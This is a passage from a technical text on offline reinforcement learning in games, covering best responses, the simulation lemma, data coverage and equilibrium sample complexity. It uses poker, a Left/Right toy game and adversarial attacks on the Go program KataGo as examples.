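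$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{500}} \approx 0.086.$$

| Final action | True value | Range of the estimate (at least 95% probability) |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| $a_2$ | 0.4 | 0.31 to 0.49 |
| $x$ | 0.9 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| $y$ | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.19 |

The ranges apply to an absorbed model. A separate model estimates the other agent's policy at Left from all 500 visits there, which reduces the margin to about 0.061.

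The backward pass starts with the final actions. At Left, $a_1$ is worth about 0.6 and $a_2$ about 0.4, so Left is worth about 0.6. At Right, $x$ is worth about 0.9 and $y$ about 0.1, so Right is worth about 0.9. The first step gives no reward itself, so the learner compares these two values and goes Right. The best response is Right, then $x$, which is worth 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5 for the random play in the record.

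The learner would prefer another action only if it underestimated $x$ by at least 0.15 or overestimated another action by at least 0.15. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is below 1 in 30,000. About 330 random episodes would be enough to find the right policy with 95% probability. These figures assume even coverage, but a record of the agents' current play could contain very few visits to Right.

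### The other agent's reply

We can run the same computation for the other agent, holding the learner's new policy fixed. The learner always goes Right and plays $x$, so the other agent earns −1 from $u$ and 0 from $v$. Its best response is always to play $v$, which leaves the learner with 0. We can predict this from the record, which contains about 25 episodes in which the learner played $x$ and the other agent played $v$.

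So a best response can itself be fully exploitable. Here, switching to one moved the pair of agents further from equilibrium. When the learner played at random, it could gain 0.4 by switching to its best response, and the other agent could gain nothing because every action does equally well against random play, so NashConv was 0.4. After the switch, the learner can gain nothing, but the other agent can gain 0.9, so NashConv is 0.9.

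The maximum in step 3 of the algorithm selects a single action in each state, so value iteration returns a deterministic policy, even where randomizing would protect the learner. In this game, random play guarantees the learner an expected return of 0.5 whatever the other agent does. Playing Right and then $x$ has an expected return equal to the probability that the other agent plays $u$, so it beats random play only when that probability is above 0.5.

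### Longer and larger games

If play has no fixed end, there is no last step to start from. The learner instead starts with a guess, usually $\hat Q^0 = 0$, and updates every state and action repeatedly. Bighashdel and colleagues write the update as

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = \hat r_i^{\sigma_{-i}}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P^{\sigma_{-i}}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \hat Q^k(s',a').$$

Each pass over all the states and actions, called a *sweep*, multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 sweeps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and after 917 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

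Suppose there are $S$ states, the learner has $A$ actions and the other agent has $B$. Averaging over the other agent's actions takes about $S^2AB$ multiplications, but the learner only has to do it once. Each sweep then takes about $S^2A$ multiplications, which is a billion with 10,000 states and 10 actions. In practice a sweep can take far fewer, because the program can skip transitions that never occurred, since their estimated probability is zero. If the record contains a million transitions, a sweep needs at most about a million multiplications, apart from any placeholders.

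Computing the best response therefore takes little compute as long as the learner can list the states. Bighashdel and colleagues use value iteration for two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. For three environments with continuous movement, they use deep reinforcement learning because there are infinitely many positions.

The usual replacement in a large game with a limited set of actions is *deep Q-learning* inside the learned model. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs a value for each action. The learner plays simulated games in which the learned model supplies the next state and reward, and the other agent's policy supplies its actions. After a simulated step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the network's value for the chosen action toward

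$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

This is the value iteration update applied to one sampled outcome instead of the average over all outcomes. The learner usually takes the action with the highest current value, but sometimes acts at random to check whether another action is better.

Nguyen and Wellman compute best responses this way in a game where two players bargain over a pool of items. They use a variant called double deep Q-learning. The maximum of several noisy values tends to be too high, so one network picks the action and an older copy evaluates it. The network has two layers of 200 units, and the share of random actions falls from 100% to 2% during training.

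Li and colleagues apply the same substitution more generally, with a framework that takes an equilibrium-finding algorithm that normally plays the real game and runs it on the learned model. A program can play as many simulated games as it has time for, which brings the policy closer to the best response in the model. But simulation adds no information about the real game, so any errors in the model remain.

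### How model errors become value errors

Small errors in a model can add up over a long game. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, everywhere in the induced decision process, the estimated reward is off by at most $e_r$ and the estimated transition probabilities are off by at most $e_p$. The transition error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, which equals the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states.

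Take any policy, and let $\Delta_h$ be the largest difference between its true value and its estimated value from step $h$ onward. Three things contribute to it:

- The reward at step $h$ is off by at most $e_r$.
- The model sends up to $e_p$ of the probability to the wrong next states. The remaining $H-h$ steps are worth between 0 and $H-h$, so this costs at most $(H-h)\,e_p$.
- The value from the next step onward may already be off by $\Delta_{h+1}$.

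Therefore $\Delta_h \le e_r + (H-h)\,e_p + \Delta_{h+1}$. Adding this up from the last step to the first gives

$$\Delta_1 \le H e_r + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\, e_p \le H e_r + \frac{H^2 e_p}{2}.$$

This result is a version of the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves it for both finite and discounted problems.

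The transition error matters more because a wrong next state can affect every later reward. If $e_r$ and $e_p$ are both 0.01, the bound for a 20-step game is 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.1, out of a maximum return of 20. For a 100-step game it is 1 + 49.5 = 50.5 out of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

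So far the bound compares two values of the same policy. To find how much the learner loses, let $\pi^*$ be the true best response and $\hat\pi$ the computed one, and write $V$ and $\hat V$ for true and estimated values. Then

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The middle term is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the estimated game. Each of the other two is at most $\Delta_1$, so the learner loses at most $2\Delta_1$. For the 100-step game this gives 101, which is more than the maximum return, so the bound guarantees nothing.

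Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is too loose for long games because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. After $t$ steps, the true and estimated distributions over states still share at least $(1-e_p)^t$ of their probability. This lowers the bound on the value error in the 100-step example from 50.5 to 37.2, and the possible loss to about 74. They also prove that their discounted bound can't be improved. In their example, play stays forever in a state with reward 1, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance of moving to a state with reward 0 and staying there.

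In a game, the errors $e_r$ and $e_p$ each have two sources, because the learner estimates both the rules and the other agent. If the estimate of the other agent's policy is off by $e_\sigma$, measured in the same way as $e_p$, then

$$e_p \le e_\sigma + e_P, \qquad e_r \le e_\sigma + e_R,$$

where $e_P$ and $e_R$ are the errors in the estimated rules and rewards. A change in the other agent's behaviour has the same effect as a bad estimate of it. In the Left/Right game, the switch from playing $u$ 90% of the time to always playing $v$ amounts to an $e_\sigma$ of 0.9 at Right, and it costs the learner exactly 0.9.

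### Why the model has to be accurate everywhere

The bound assumes that the errors are small everywhere, including for actions that rarely appear in the dataset. This is a very strong assumption, and value iteration is sensitive to violations of it because taking the maximum favours actions that the model overvalues.

For instance, suppose an absorbed model of the Left/Right game has the values of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $x$ exactly right, but the record contains $y$ only once in 1,000 episodes. The other agent had a 10% chance of playing $v$ in that episode. If it did, the model values $y$ at 1, and value iteration chooses Right then $y$. The learner then expects 1 but gets 0.1 on average. The model's average error over the record is only 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009, so a check of its average accuracy would show almost nothing wrong.

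Other versions of the lemma don't require the model to be accurate everywhere. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the transition error over the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits in the model. Because the loss bound compares two policies, the model then has to be accurate only for the states and actions that either the computed policy or the true best response visits.

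The record, however, measures accuracy along the behaviour policy's path. The average error along another policy's path can be larger by a factor of up to that policy's concentrability. In the example, a policy that always plays $y$ has a concentrability of 1,000, so the error can reach 1,000 × 0.0009 = 0.9, which is the error that misled the learner. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma with separate terms for the model's error on the data and for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data. A neural network's low training error limits only the first term.

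### How much data a single agent needs

Finding a best response to a fixed opponent is a single-agent problem. For such problems, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the learner needs much less than an accurate estimate of every transition probability, even though the simulation lemma seems to require one.

Their algorithm is the backward pass with one main change. It subtracts a penalty from each action's value, and the penalty is larger when the record contains fewer examples of the action. This is a form of *pessimism*, and it stops a lucky result like the single $y$ above from deciding the policy. Let $C^*$ be the concentrability of the optimal policy. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value with high probability, the algorithm needs about

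$$\frac{H^3 S C^*}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes,} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H^4 S C^*}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ recorded steps,}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For discounted problems the requirement is $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. Li, Shi and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can manage with substantially less data in the worst case.

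Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. Li, Shi and colleagues checked this on a gambling problem in which a player bets on coin flips until reaching 50 dollars or going broke. As the sample grew from 54 to about 22,000, the shortfall from the optimal value shrank in proportion to the sample size to the power −0.502, close to the predicted −0.5. Plain value iteration did worse throughout, especially with little data.

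The number of episodes required also grows in proportion to $C^*$. For the random record of the Left/Right game, $C^*$ is 4, because the best response always ends in $x$ and random play ends there a quarter of the time. If only 1% of recorded episodes had ended in $x$, $C^*$ would be at least 100, and the number of episodes given by the formula would be at least 25 times as large.

The formula grows with $S$, while the number of transition probabilities grows with $S^2$. In a large game, a record can therefore be far too small to estimate the model accurately but still large enough to find a good policy. Li, Shi and colleagues write that the method can work "even when model estimation is completely off". It can because value iteration uses the transition probabilities only to compute the average value of what comes next. That average can be accurate even if most of the estimated probabilities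 are inaccurate, just as a poll can estimate a country's average income without estimating how many people earn each amount.

Earlier results for model-based methods either required about $H^2$ times as much data or reached the optimal rate only once the record had more than about $H^9SC^*$ steps. For a ten-step game, that threshold is a billion times $SC^*$. Later reviews, including *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the question as settled for problems with finitely many states. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), model-based methods achieve the best possible data efficiency even when data are very scarce, though they need more memory and computation. Methods that don't build a model use less memory, but it is still unknown whether they can match this efficiency in every case while still using less memory.

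Applying the result to a best response raises some complications. If the learner has to remember the history of play, then $S$ counts histories and can be enormous. Li, Shi and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the reward for each of its actions. In a game, that reward depends on what the other agent does, so the learner doesn't know its average even if it knows the scoring rules. The learner can instead include the outcome of each step in the next state, which makes the reward a known function of the state but adds states and one more step. The result also applies only to one learner facing a fixed opponent, and finding an equilibrium requires broader coverage.

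The formula is also little help in deciding whether a particular record is large enough. The constant in the discounted proof is about 3 million, which Li, Shi and colleagues call conservative. More fundamentally, the learner usually can't work out $C^*$ from the record. Li, Shi and colleagues give an example with $K$ recorded episodes, in which the behaviour policy takes one of two actions with probability $1/K$. $C^*$ is close to 1 if the rare action is the worse one and $K$ if it is the better one. When $K$ is large, there is about a 37% chance that the rare action never occurs in the record, and the learner then can't tell which of these values $C^*$ has.

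## Why play under the current strategies misses what a best response needs

Most records come from agents playing their usual strategies. These records contain plenty of data on the situations those strategies lead to, but a best response usually leads to other situations, because it has to differ from the recorded play to improve on it.

Suppose A has almost never served short to B. To decide whether to start doing so, A needs to know how B returns a short serve, which shots A could play next, and how B would reply to each. All of this happens after a short serve, so changing the first shot makes the entire rally unfamiliar.

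### How the gap grows along a path

The probability of a particular course of play is a product of three things: the learner's action probabilities, the other agent's action probabilities, and the probabilities of chance events. If only the learner changes its policy, from $\beta_i$ to $\pi_i$, the other two cancel when we compare the new probability of a history $h$ with the old one:

$$\frac{\Pr(h \mid \pi_i, \sigma_{-i})}{\Pr(h \mid \beta_i, \sigma_{-i})} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)}{\beta_i(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

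Here $a_k$ is the learner's $k$-th action and $h_k$ is the history before it. A deterministic best response takes its chosen action with probability 1, so even mild differences multiply quickly. If the recorded A picked the best shot half the time at each of 20 decisions, the ratio is $2^{20}$, and only about one recorded match in a million followed the best response throughout. If A picked it 10% of the time, the ratio reaches 100,000 after five decisions.

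When the other agent also changes, its ratio multiplies the learner's. Chen and colleagues use the opponent's ratio to reweight a record so that it resembles play against a different opponent. They warn that individual weights can drop to zero or become very large, which makes training unstable.

The product applies to whole histories, and the problem is less severe when different histories lead back to the same state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an example with an odd number of positions arranged in a circle. Suppose the recorded policy steps clockwise 10% of the time and the new policy does so 90% of the time. By the formula in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the ratio for a sequence of ten steps has a variance of about 1.2 billion. But in the long run both policies visit every position equally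 often, so the ratio for any position and direction is never more than 0.9/0.1 = 9. A learner that estimates the effect of each step separately can therefore learn from this record.

Table tennis has some of this structure, since every point starts with a serve. Poker has much less of it, because each sequence of bets leads to its own branch of the game. Paths also stop merging when the learner has to remember the history to infer which plan the other agent drew.

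When a dataset is small, it can even be hard to tell how poorly it covers a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the variance of the ratio from 100,000 simulated episodes. The estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance can only grow with the number of steps. The sequences that contribute most to the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

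In a game, the other agent can also keep the learner out of certain situations. In *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2023) trained seven models of a game in which two players pick apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Each model was trained on a million recorded steps, and only the policies that generated the data differed. The model trained on data from two skilled policies was the most accurate at predicting what the players would see next, but it predicted only 26% of the rewards that occurred. Including data from a random policy raised this to 37%. The margins of error overlap, but the difference is plausible because skilled players leave few apples, so their games contain few successful picks.

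### A sparse record of the Left/Right game

In the Left/Right game, $a_1$ is worth 0.6 and $a_2$ 0.4 after Left, and $x$ is worth 0.9 and $y$ 0.1 after Right, so the best response is Right then $x$. It was easy to find in the earlier calculation because the recorded learner had chosen at random.

Suppose instead that the learner's current mix goes Right once in 1,000 episodes on average and then always plays $y$. After Left it still chooses at random, so 1,000 episodes give a good estimate of what Left is worth. For Right, the learner faces one of these cases:

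| Visits to Right in 1,000 episodes | Probability | Computed policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | Left, $a_1$ | 0.6 |
| One, and $y$ scored 0 | 0.33 | Left, $a_1$ | 0.6 |
| One, and $y$ scored 1 | 0.04 | Right, $y$ | 0.1 |
| Two or more | 0.26 | Nearly always Left, $a_1$ | 0.6 |

The learner usually keeps playing Left and forgoes 0.3. In about 4% of records, a single lucky $y$ misleads it, as in the earlier example. On average, it falls short of the best response by about 0.32.

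With a million episodes, the learner has about 1,000 visits to Right, enough to estimate that $y$ is worth about 0.1 and avoid it. But the data still contain no plays of $x$, so the learner stays Left and loses 0.3. A thousand times as much data has improved the result by only 0.02, and no amount of further data from the same policy would show what $x$ does.

These results assume that the model gives $x$ a value below 0.6. A default value of 1 would make the learner choose $x$, but it would do the same for any other untried action, however bad.

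### What known rules can and cannot fill in

A learner that knows how the game is scored, but not how the other agent plays, can evaluate $x$ without having played it. The two agents move at the same time, so the other agent's choice doesn't depend on whether the learner plays $x$ or $y$. On any recorded visit where the other agent played $u$, $x$ would have scored 1.

If the learner assumes 50:50 play where it has no observations, its chance of finding the best response from 1,000 episodes rises from zero to about 56%. With a million episodes, the learner is almost certain to find it.

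But the learner can't infer the other agent's habits from the rules. About 40% of the 1,000-episode records still lead it to stay Left, mostly because they contain no visits to Right. The 4% chance of choosing $y$ doesn't change either, because one visit on which the other agent played $v$ makes the model predict $v$ every time. And if the current policy never went Right, the learner would have no evidence about the other agent's play there, no matter how long the record was or how well it knew the rules.

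### Missed opportunities and lucky errors

The example contains two errors with different causes. A *missed opportunity* occurs when the learner passes over a good action because the record has too little evidence for it, as when the learner stays Left. The other error is the *selection of overestimated actions*, as when the learner chooses $y$ after one lucky result. Value iteration takes a maximum over estimated values, so it tends to select overestimated actions, whereas underestimating a bad action does not change the policy.

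The selection error becomes more likely as the number of options grows. Suppose ten rarely tried actions each pay 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the dataset records each action once. The chance that at least one scored 1 is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. With 50 such actions, it is over 99%. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest is almost certain to be too high. Value iteration then carries this value backward, so every earlier state that can lead to the overestimated action looks better than it is.

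A learner that could still play would discover the mistake after trying $y$ a few times. An offline learner never gets this feedback.

Chen and colleagues produced the selection error in a version of rock-paper-scissors that gave player 2 an extra action, Rock2, with the same payoffs as rock. Rock2 appeared only once in the dataset, against scissors, so it seemed to win every time. A learner with no penalty for actions with little data learned to play Rock2 with probability 1, which an opponent can always beat by playing paper. Learners with a penalty avoided this mistake and came close to an equilibrium.

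A second dataset from the same experiments shows why avoiding unfamiliar actions isn't always right. In it, player 2 only ever played rock, which player 1 could beat with paper. Rock would then earn the worst possible payoff, so player 2 could not do worse by trying something else. A smaller penalty on unfamiliar actions made the players less exploitable in this case. The penalty protects against errors that make an action look better than it is, but it can also make the learner miss good ones.

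### Why self-play data failed in poker

Poker is a good test of the part that known rules leave open, since everyone knows the rules and the learner only has to estimate the opponent. The comparison by Johanson and Bowling used an opponent called Orange, which was slightly too aggressive because its designers had built it for a version of poker where the winner receives 7% extra. In the simplified game that they solved, a perfect counter-strategy could win 28 millibets per game from Orange. (A millibet is a thousandth of a bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per game.)

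The model that proved useless was built from a million games of Orange against itself, and the better one from a million of Orange's games against Probe, a simple agent that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability. From each model, Johanson and Bowling computed counter-strategies that relied on it to different degrees, up to a full best response.

Self-play gives the most data on the situations that Orange usually reaches, but a counter-strategy steers the game away from them. As a result, the computed strategy was largely a response to the model's default assumption that Orange would call.

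Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, had found the same thing with another program, PsOpti4, and gave two reasons. First, a self-play partner sometimes folds, which ends the hand before PsOpti4 has made its later decisions. Second, some situations never come up in self-play. PsOpti4 considers at most three bets in a betting round, although the rules allow four, so two copies of it never reach a fourth. When another player makes the fourth bet, PsOpti4 leaves it out when counting the pot and then misjudges its later decisions. Johanson writes that "no amount of self-play will uncover" such weaknesses. The fourth bet corresponds to $x$ in the Left/Right game.

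Johanson computed a response to PsOpti4 from a million games between PsOpti4 and Probe. The response won 137 millibets per game from PsOpti4, while a strategy close to equilibrium won only 36. A learner can therefore gain a lot from the right record, but collecting this one required making PsOpti4 play against Probe, which a learner with a fixed record can't do.

Even the Probe data didn't remove the selection error. As Johanson and Bowling's counter-strategies relied more on the model of Orange, they did better against the model but eventually worse against Orange itself. This happened even with a version that ignored the model wherever it had no observations, so the default wasn't the only cause. The counter-strategy also exploited chance patterns in decisions late in a hand, which have few observations each because the data are spread over more possible hands and bets.

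### Go programs and the positions they rarely meet

The same kind of gap can remain in a program that has played an enormous number of games. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, learned by playing against itself, so its training data consisted mainly of positions that its own style of play produces.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which is rare in self-play, and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs,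 so it isn't a strong player in general.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version, even when that version used little search. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against a version that searched much more deeply.

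Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two further defences. One was to alternate nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Each defence failed against an adversary trained specifically to beat it:

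| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
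| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All of these attacks use rings of slightly different shapes. Tseng and colleagues found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it won less often against deeper search.

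The defences made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed adversary is easy. But the protection doesn't carry over to variations of the attack that look almost the same to a human. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, they consider self-play training a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may have little incentive to explore the positions these attacks exploit.

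In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) mixed convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games by the original adversary. Earlier defences also worked against old adversaries but then failed against new ones, so this result doesn't show that the mixed network would withstand an adversary trained against it.

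The Go adversaries played huge numbers of games against the actual program and could query its network in any position, so they were not offline learners. Their success shows that good responses to a self-play program can be far from the program's usual games, but not that a learner could find those responses from a record of those games.

An expert Go player on Wang's team learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. But those records already contained the winning strategy, which would rarely appear in KataGo's games against itself.

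## What data are enough: one fixed opponent and a full equilibrium

Data that cover one way of playing are enough to compute a best response to one fixed opponent. Finding a Nash equilibrium takes much more coverage, and even an unlimited record of perfect equilibrium play may not be enough.

### Three coverage conditions

The concentrability $C(\pi)$, the largest ratio of a target policy's occupancy to the data's, is finite if the data cover the target. Write $\mu$ for the learner's policy, $\nu$ for the other agent's policy, and $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$ for a Nash equilibrium. Cui and Du compare three conditions on a dataset, each stronger than the one before:

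- *Single-policy coverage*: $C(\pi)$ is finite for one target joint policy $\pi$. When the goal is an equilibrium, the target is $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$.
- *Unilateral coverage*: $C(\mu^*, \nu)$ and $C(\mu, \nu^*)$ are finite for every $\mu$ and every $\nu$. The data then cover the equilibrium and everything that can happen when one agent departs from it.
- *Uniform coverage*: the data cover every combination of state and actions at every step.

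Suppose two agents each choose once from ten actions, and each has a single action it always plays in equilibrium. Single-policy coverage then requires data on 1 of the 100 action combinations, unilateral coverage requires 19 (the equilibrium's row and column in the payoff table), and uniform coverage requires all 100.

The differences grow with the length of the game. With five steps, three actions per agent at each step, and a state that includes the whole history, there are $9^5$ = 59,049 possible courses of play. A deterministic equilibrium follows one of them. Unilateral coverage requires the $3^5 + 3^5 - 1$ = 485 of them in which at most one agent ever departs from the equilibrium.

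The three conditions can coincide if the equilibrium uses every action. In the serving game, each player randomizes over both options, so equilibrium play alone visits all four combinations.

There is also a limit to how good unilateral coverage can be. For a single agent, data from the optimal policy have a concentrability of 1, the lowest possible value. In a game, Yan and colleagues note that the unilateral version is never below the larger of the two action counts. If the other agent has ten actions, it might switch to any one of them and play it every time, but at least one of the ten makes up no more than a tenth of the data, so the ratio for that action is at least 10.

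### One fixed opponent

If the other agent always follows the same $\nu$, the data only need to cover the learner's best response played against $\nu$. The single-agent result of Li, Shi and colleagues then applies, where $C^*$ is the concentrability of that one joint policy.

The learner can do without data on the alternatives to the best response because a pessimistic method, with high probability, estimates every policy's value at or below its true value. If the data cover the best response well, the estimate for the best response is also close to its true value. The method picks the policy with the highest estimate, so that policy's true value must be nearly as high as the best response's.

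In the Left/Right game, for example, a record in which the learner always went Right and then played $x$ would be enough. This policy's pessimistic value would approach 0.9, and every other policy would get the lowest possible value, 0.

Measuring the learner's own weakness is harder. Finding a damaging reply to the learner's policy requires data that cover that reply, but showing that none exists requires data that cover every reply the other agent could make, or enough of them to rule out the rest. Confirming an equilibrium requires showing this for both agents.

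### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

Cui and Du prove that single-policy coverage can't guarantee finding an equilibrium, using two games with a single decision. The learner picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and tries to maximize the payoff. At the same time, the other agent picks $b_1$ or $b_2$ and tries to minimize it. The games differ in one payoff:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
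| $a_2$ | 0 in Game 1, 1 in Game 2 | 0.75 |

In Game 1, $b_1$ is better for the other agent whatever the learner does, and the learner's best reply to it is $a_1$. The only equilibrium is therefore $(a_1, b_1)$, with a payoff of 0.25. In Game 2, $a_2$ is better for the learner whatever the other agent does, and the other agent's best reply is $b_2$. The only equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$, with a payoff of 0.75.

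Now suppose the record contains the combinations $(a_1, b_1)$, $(a_1, b_2)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ equally often, but never $(a_2, b_1)$. The two games then produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however long the record is. The record covers each game's equilibrium and lacks only one deviation from it, which is the learner's switch from $a_1$ to $a_2$ in Game 1 and the other agent's switch from $b_2$ to $b_1$ in Game 2.

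To calculate the resulting loss, suppose an algorithm outputs policies in which the learner plays $a_2$ with probability $p$ and the other agent plays $b_1$ with probability $q$. Because the games are zero-sum, NashConv equals the most the learner could earn against the other agent's policy, minus the least the learner's policy could earn against any policy of the other agent.

- In Game 1, the learner could earn at least $0.5 - 0.25q$ by playing $a_1$, and the other agent could hold the learner to $0.25 - 0.25p$ by playing $b_1$. NashConv is therefore at least $0.25 + 0.25(p - q)$.
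- In Game 2, the learner could earn $0.75 + 0.25q$ by playing $a_2$, and the other agent could hold the learner to at most $0.5 + 0.25p$ by playing $b_2$. NashConv is therefore at least $0.25 - 0.25(p - q)$.

These two lower bounds add up to 0.5, so any algorithm has a NashConv of at least 0.25 in at least one of the games. If both agents randomize equally, NashConv is exactly 0.25 in each game.

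The same record is enough to find some best responses. If the other agent always plays $b_2$, the data show that $a_1$ earns 0.5 and $a_2$ earns 0.75, so the learner should play $a_2$ in either game. The missing payoff matters only when the other agent can change its action.

Cui and Du extend the example to games with more actions, longer games and games where players take turns. They conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage can guarantee finding an equilibrium in the worst case, though a learner can sometimes find one with less coverage. Suppose payoffs can't exceed 1, and both payoffs for $a_1$ are 1 instead of 0.25 and 0.5. Then $(a_1, b_1)$ is an equilibrium whatever the missing payoff is, because the learner already gets the maximum and the other agent can't reduce it.

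### How much data an equilibrium takes

Cui and Du prove that an algorithm called *pessimistic Nash value iteration* can learn an equilibrium from data with unilateral coverage. It works backward through the game like ordinary value iteration, but keeps two sets of values. The low values subtract a penalty for poorly observed combinations, which is pessimistic for the learner. The high values add the penalty, which is pessimistic for the other agent. At each state, the algorithm solves a small zero-sum game for each set, taking the learner's policy $\hat\mu$ from the low version and the other agent's policy $\hat\nu$ from the high version.

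The proof explains why the data must cover $\mu^*$ against every possible opponent. Let $V^*$ be the equilibrium value of the true game, $\underline V$ the value of the low version, and $\underline\nu$ the other agent's equilibrium policy in the low version. With high probability:

1. The learner's policy $\hat\mu$ really guarantees at least $\underline V$, because the low version doesn't overstate any value.
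2. The equilibrium policy $\mu^*$ earns at least $V^*$ against $\underline\nu$ in the true game, because it earns at least that against anyone.
3. In the low version, $\mu^*$ earns at most $\underline V$ against $\underline\nu$, because $\underline\nu$ is part of an equilibrium there.

The shortfall of $\hat\mu$ is therefore at most the difference between the value of $\mu^*$ against $\underline\nu$ in the true game and in the low version. This difference is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path of $(\mu^*, \underline\nu)$. The penalties are small if the data cover that path. But $\underline\nu$ is a result of the calculation and could be almost any policy, so the data have to cover $\mu^*$ against every $\nu$. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, so the data also have to cover $\nu^*$ against every $\mu$.

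As before, there are $S$ states, $A$ and $B$ actions for the two agents, and $H$ steps, but $C^*$ is now the unilateral concentrability, meaning the largest ratio over all one-sided deviations. To bring NashConv below $\varepsilon$ with high probability, a refined version of the algorithm needs about

$$\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes,}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee starts once the record has about $C^*SABH^4$ episodes. Compared with the single-agent requirement, the new factor is $AB$, the number of joint actions. In games where players take turns, the same algorithm doesn't need this factor, because such games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

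Yan and colleagues reduced the product to a sum for simultaneous moves. Their algorithm also runs value iteration twice with opposite penalties, but it sets the penalties according to how much the value of the next state varies. For a discounted game it needs about

$$\frac{C^*_{\text{clipped}}\, S (A + B)}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2} \text{ recorded transitions.}$$

If each agent has 100 actions, $AB$ is 10,000 and $A+B$ is 200. The coefficient $C^*_{\text{clipped}}$ is defined like $C^*$, except that it counts any occupancy above $1/(S(A+B))$ as equal to that number, so it is never larger than $C^*$.

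Clipping matters because $C^*$ grows with the number of actions. In a repeated game with one state, ten actions per agent and a deterministic equilibrium, suppose the data are spread evenly over the 19 relevant combinations. Then $C^*$ is 19, so $C^*SAB$ is 1,900, and replacing $AB$ with $A+B$ still leaves 380. But $C^*_{\text{clipped}}$ is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, so the requirement, ignoring the horizon and the accuracy, is 0.95 × 20 = 19, or one unit of data per relevant combination.

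Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their result up to logarithmic factors, so the sum is essentially the best possible "for a broad regime of interest". They assume that transitions are drawn independently, which is a convenient simplification because the steps of a real episode are linked.

In another 2022 result, Cui and Du attach the penalty to whole strategies instead of individual combinations. Their method needs about $C^*S(A+B)H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. It extends to games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, but the computation is intractable in those games.

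### Using structure to fill gaps

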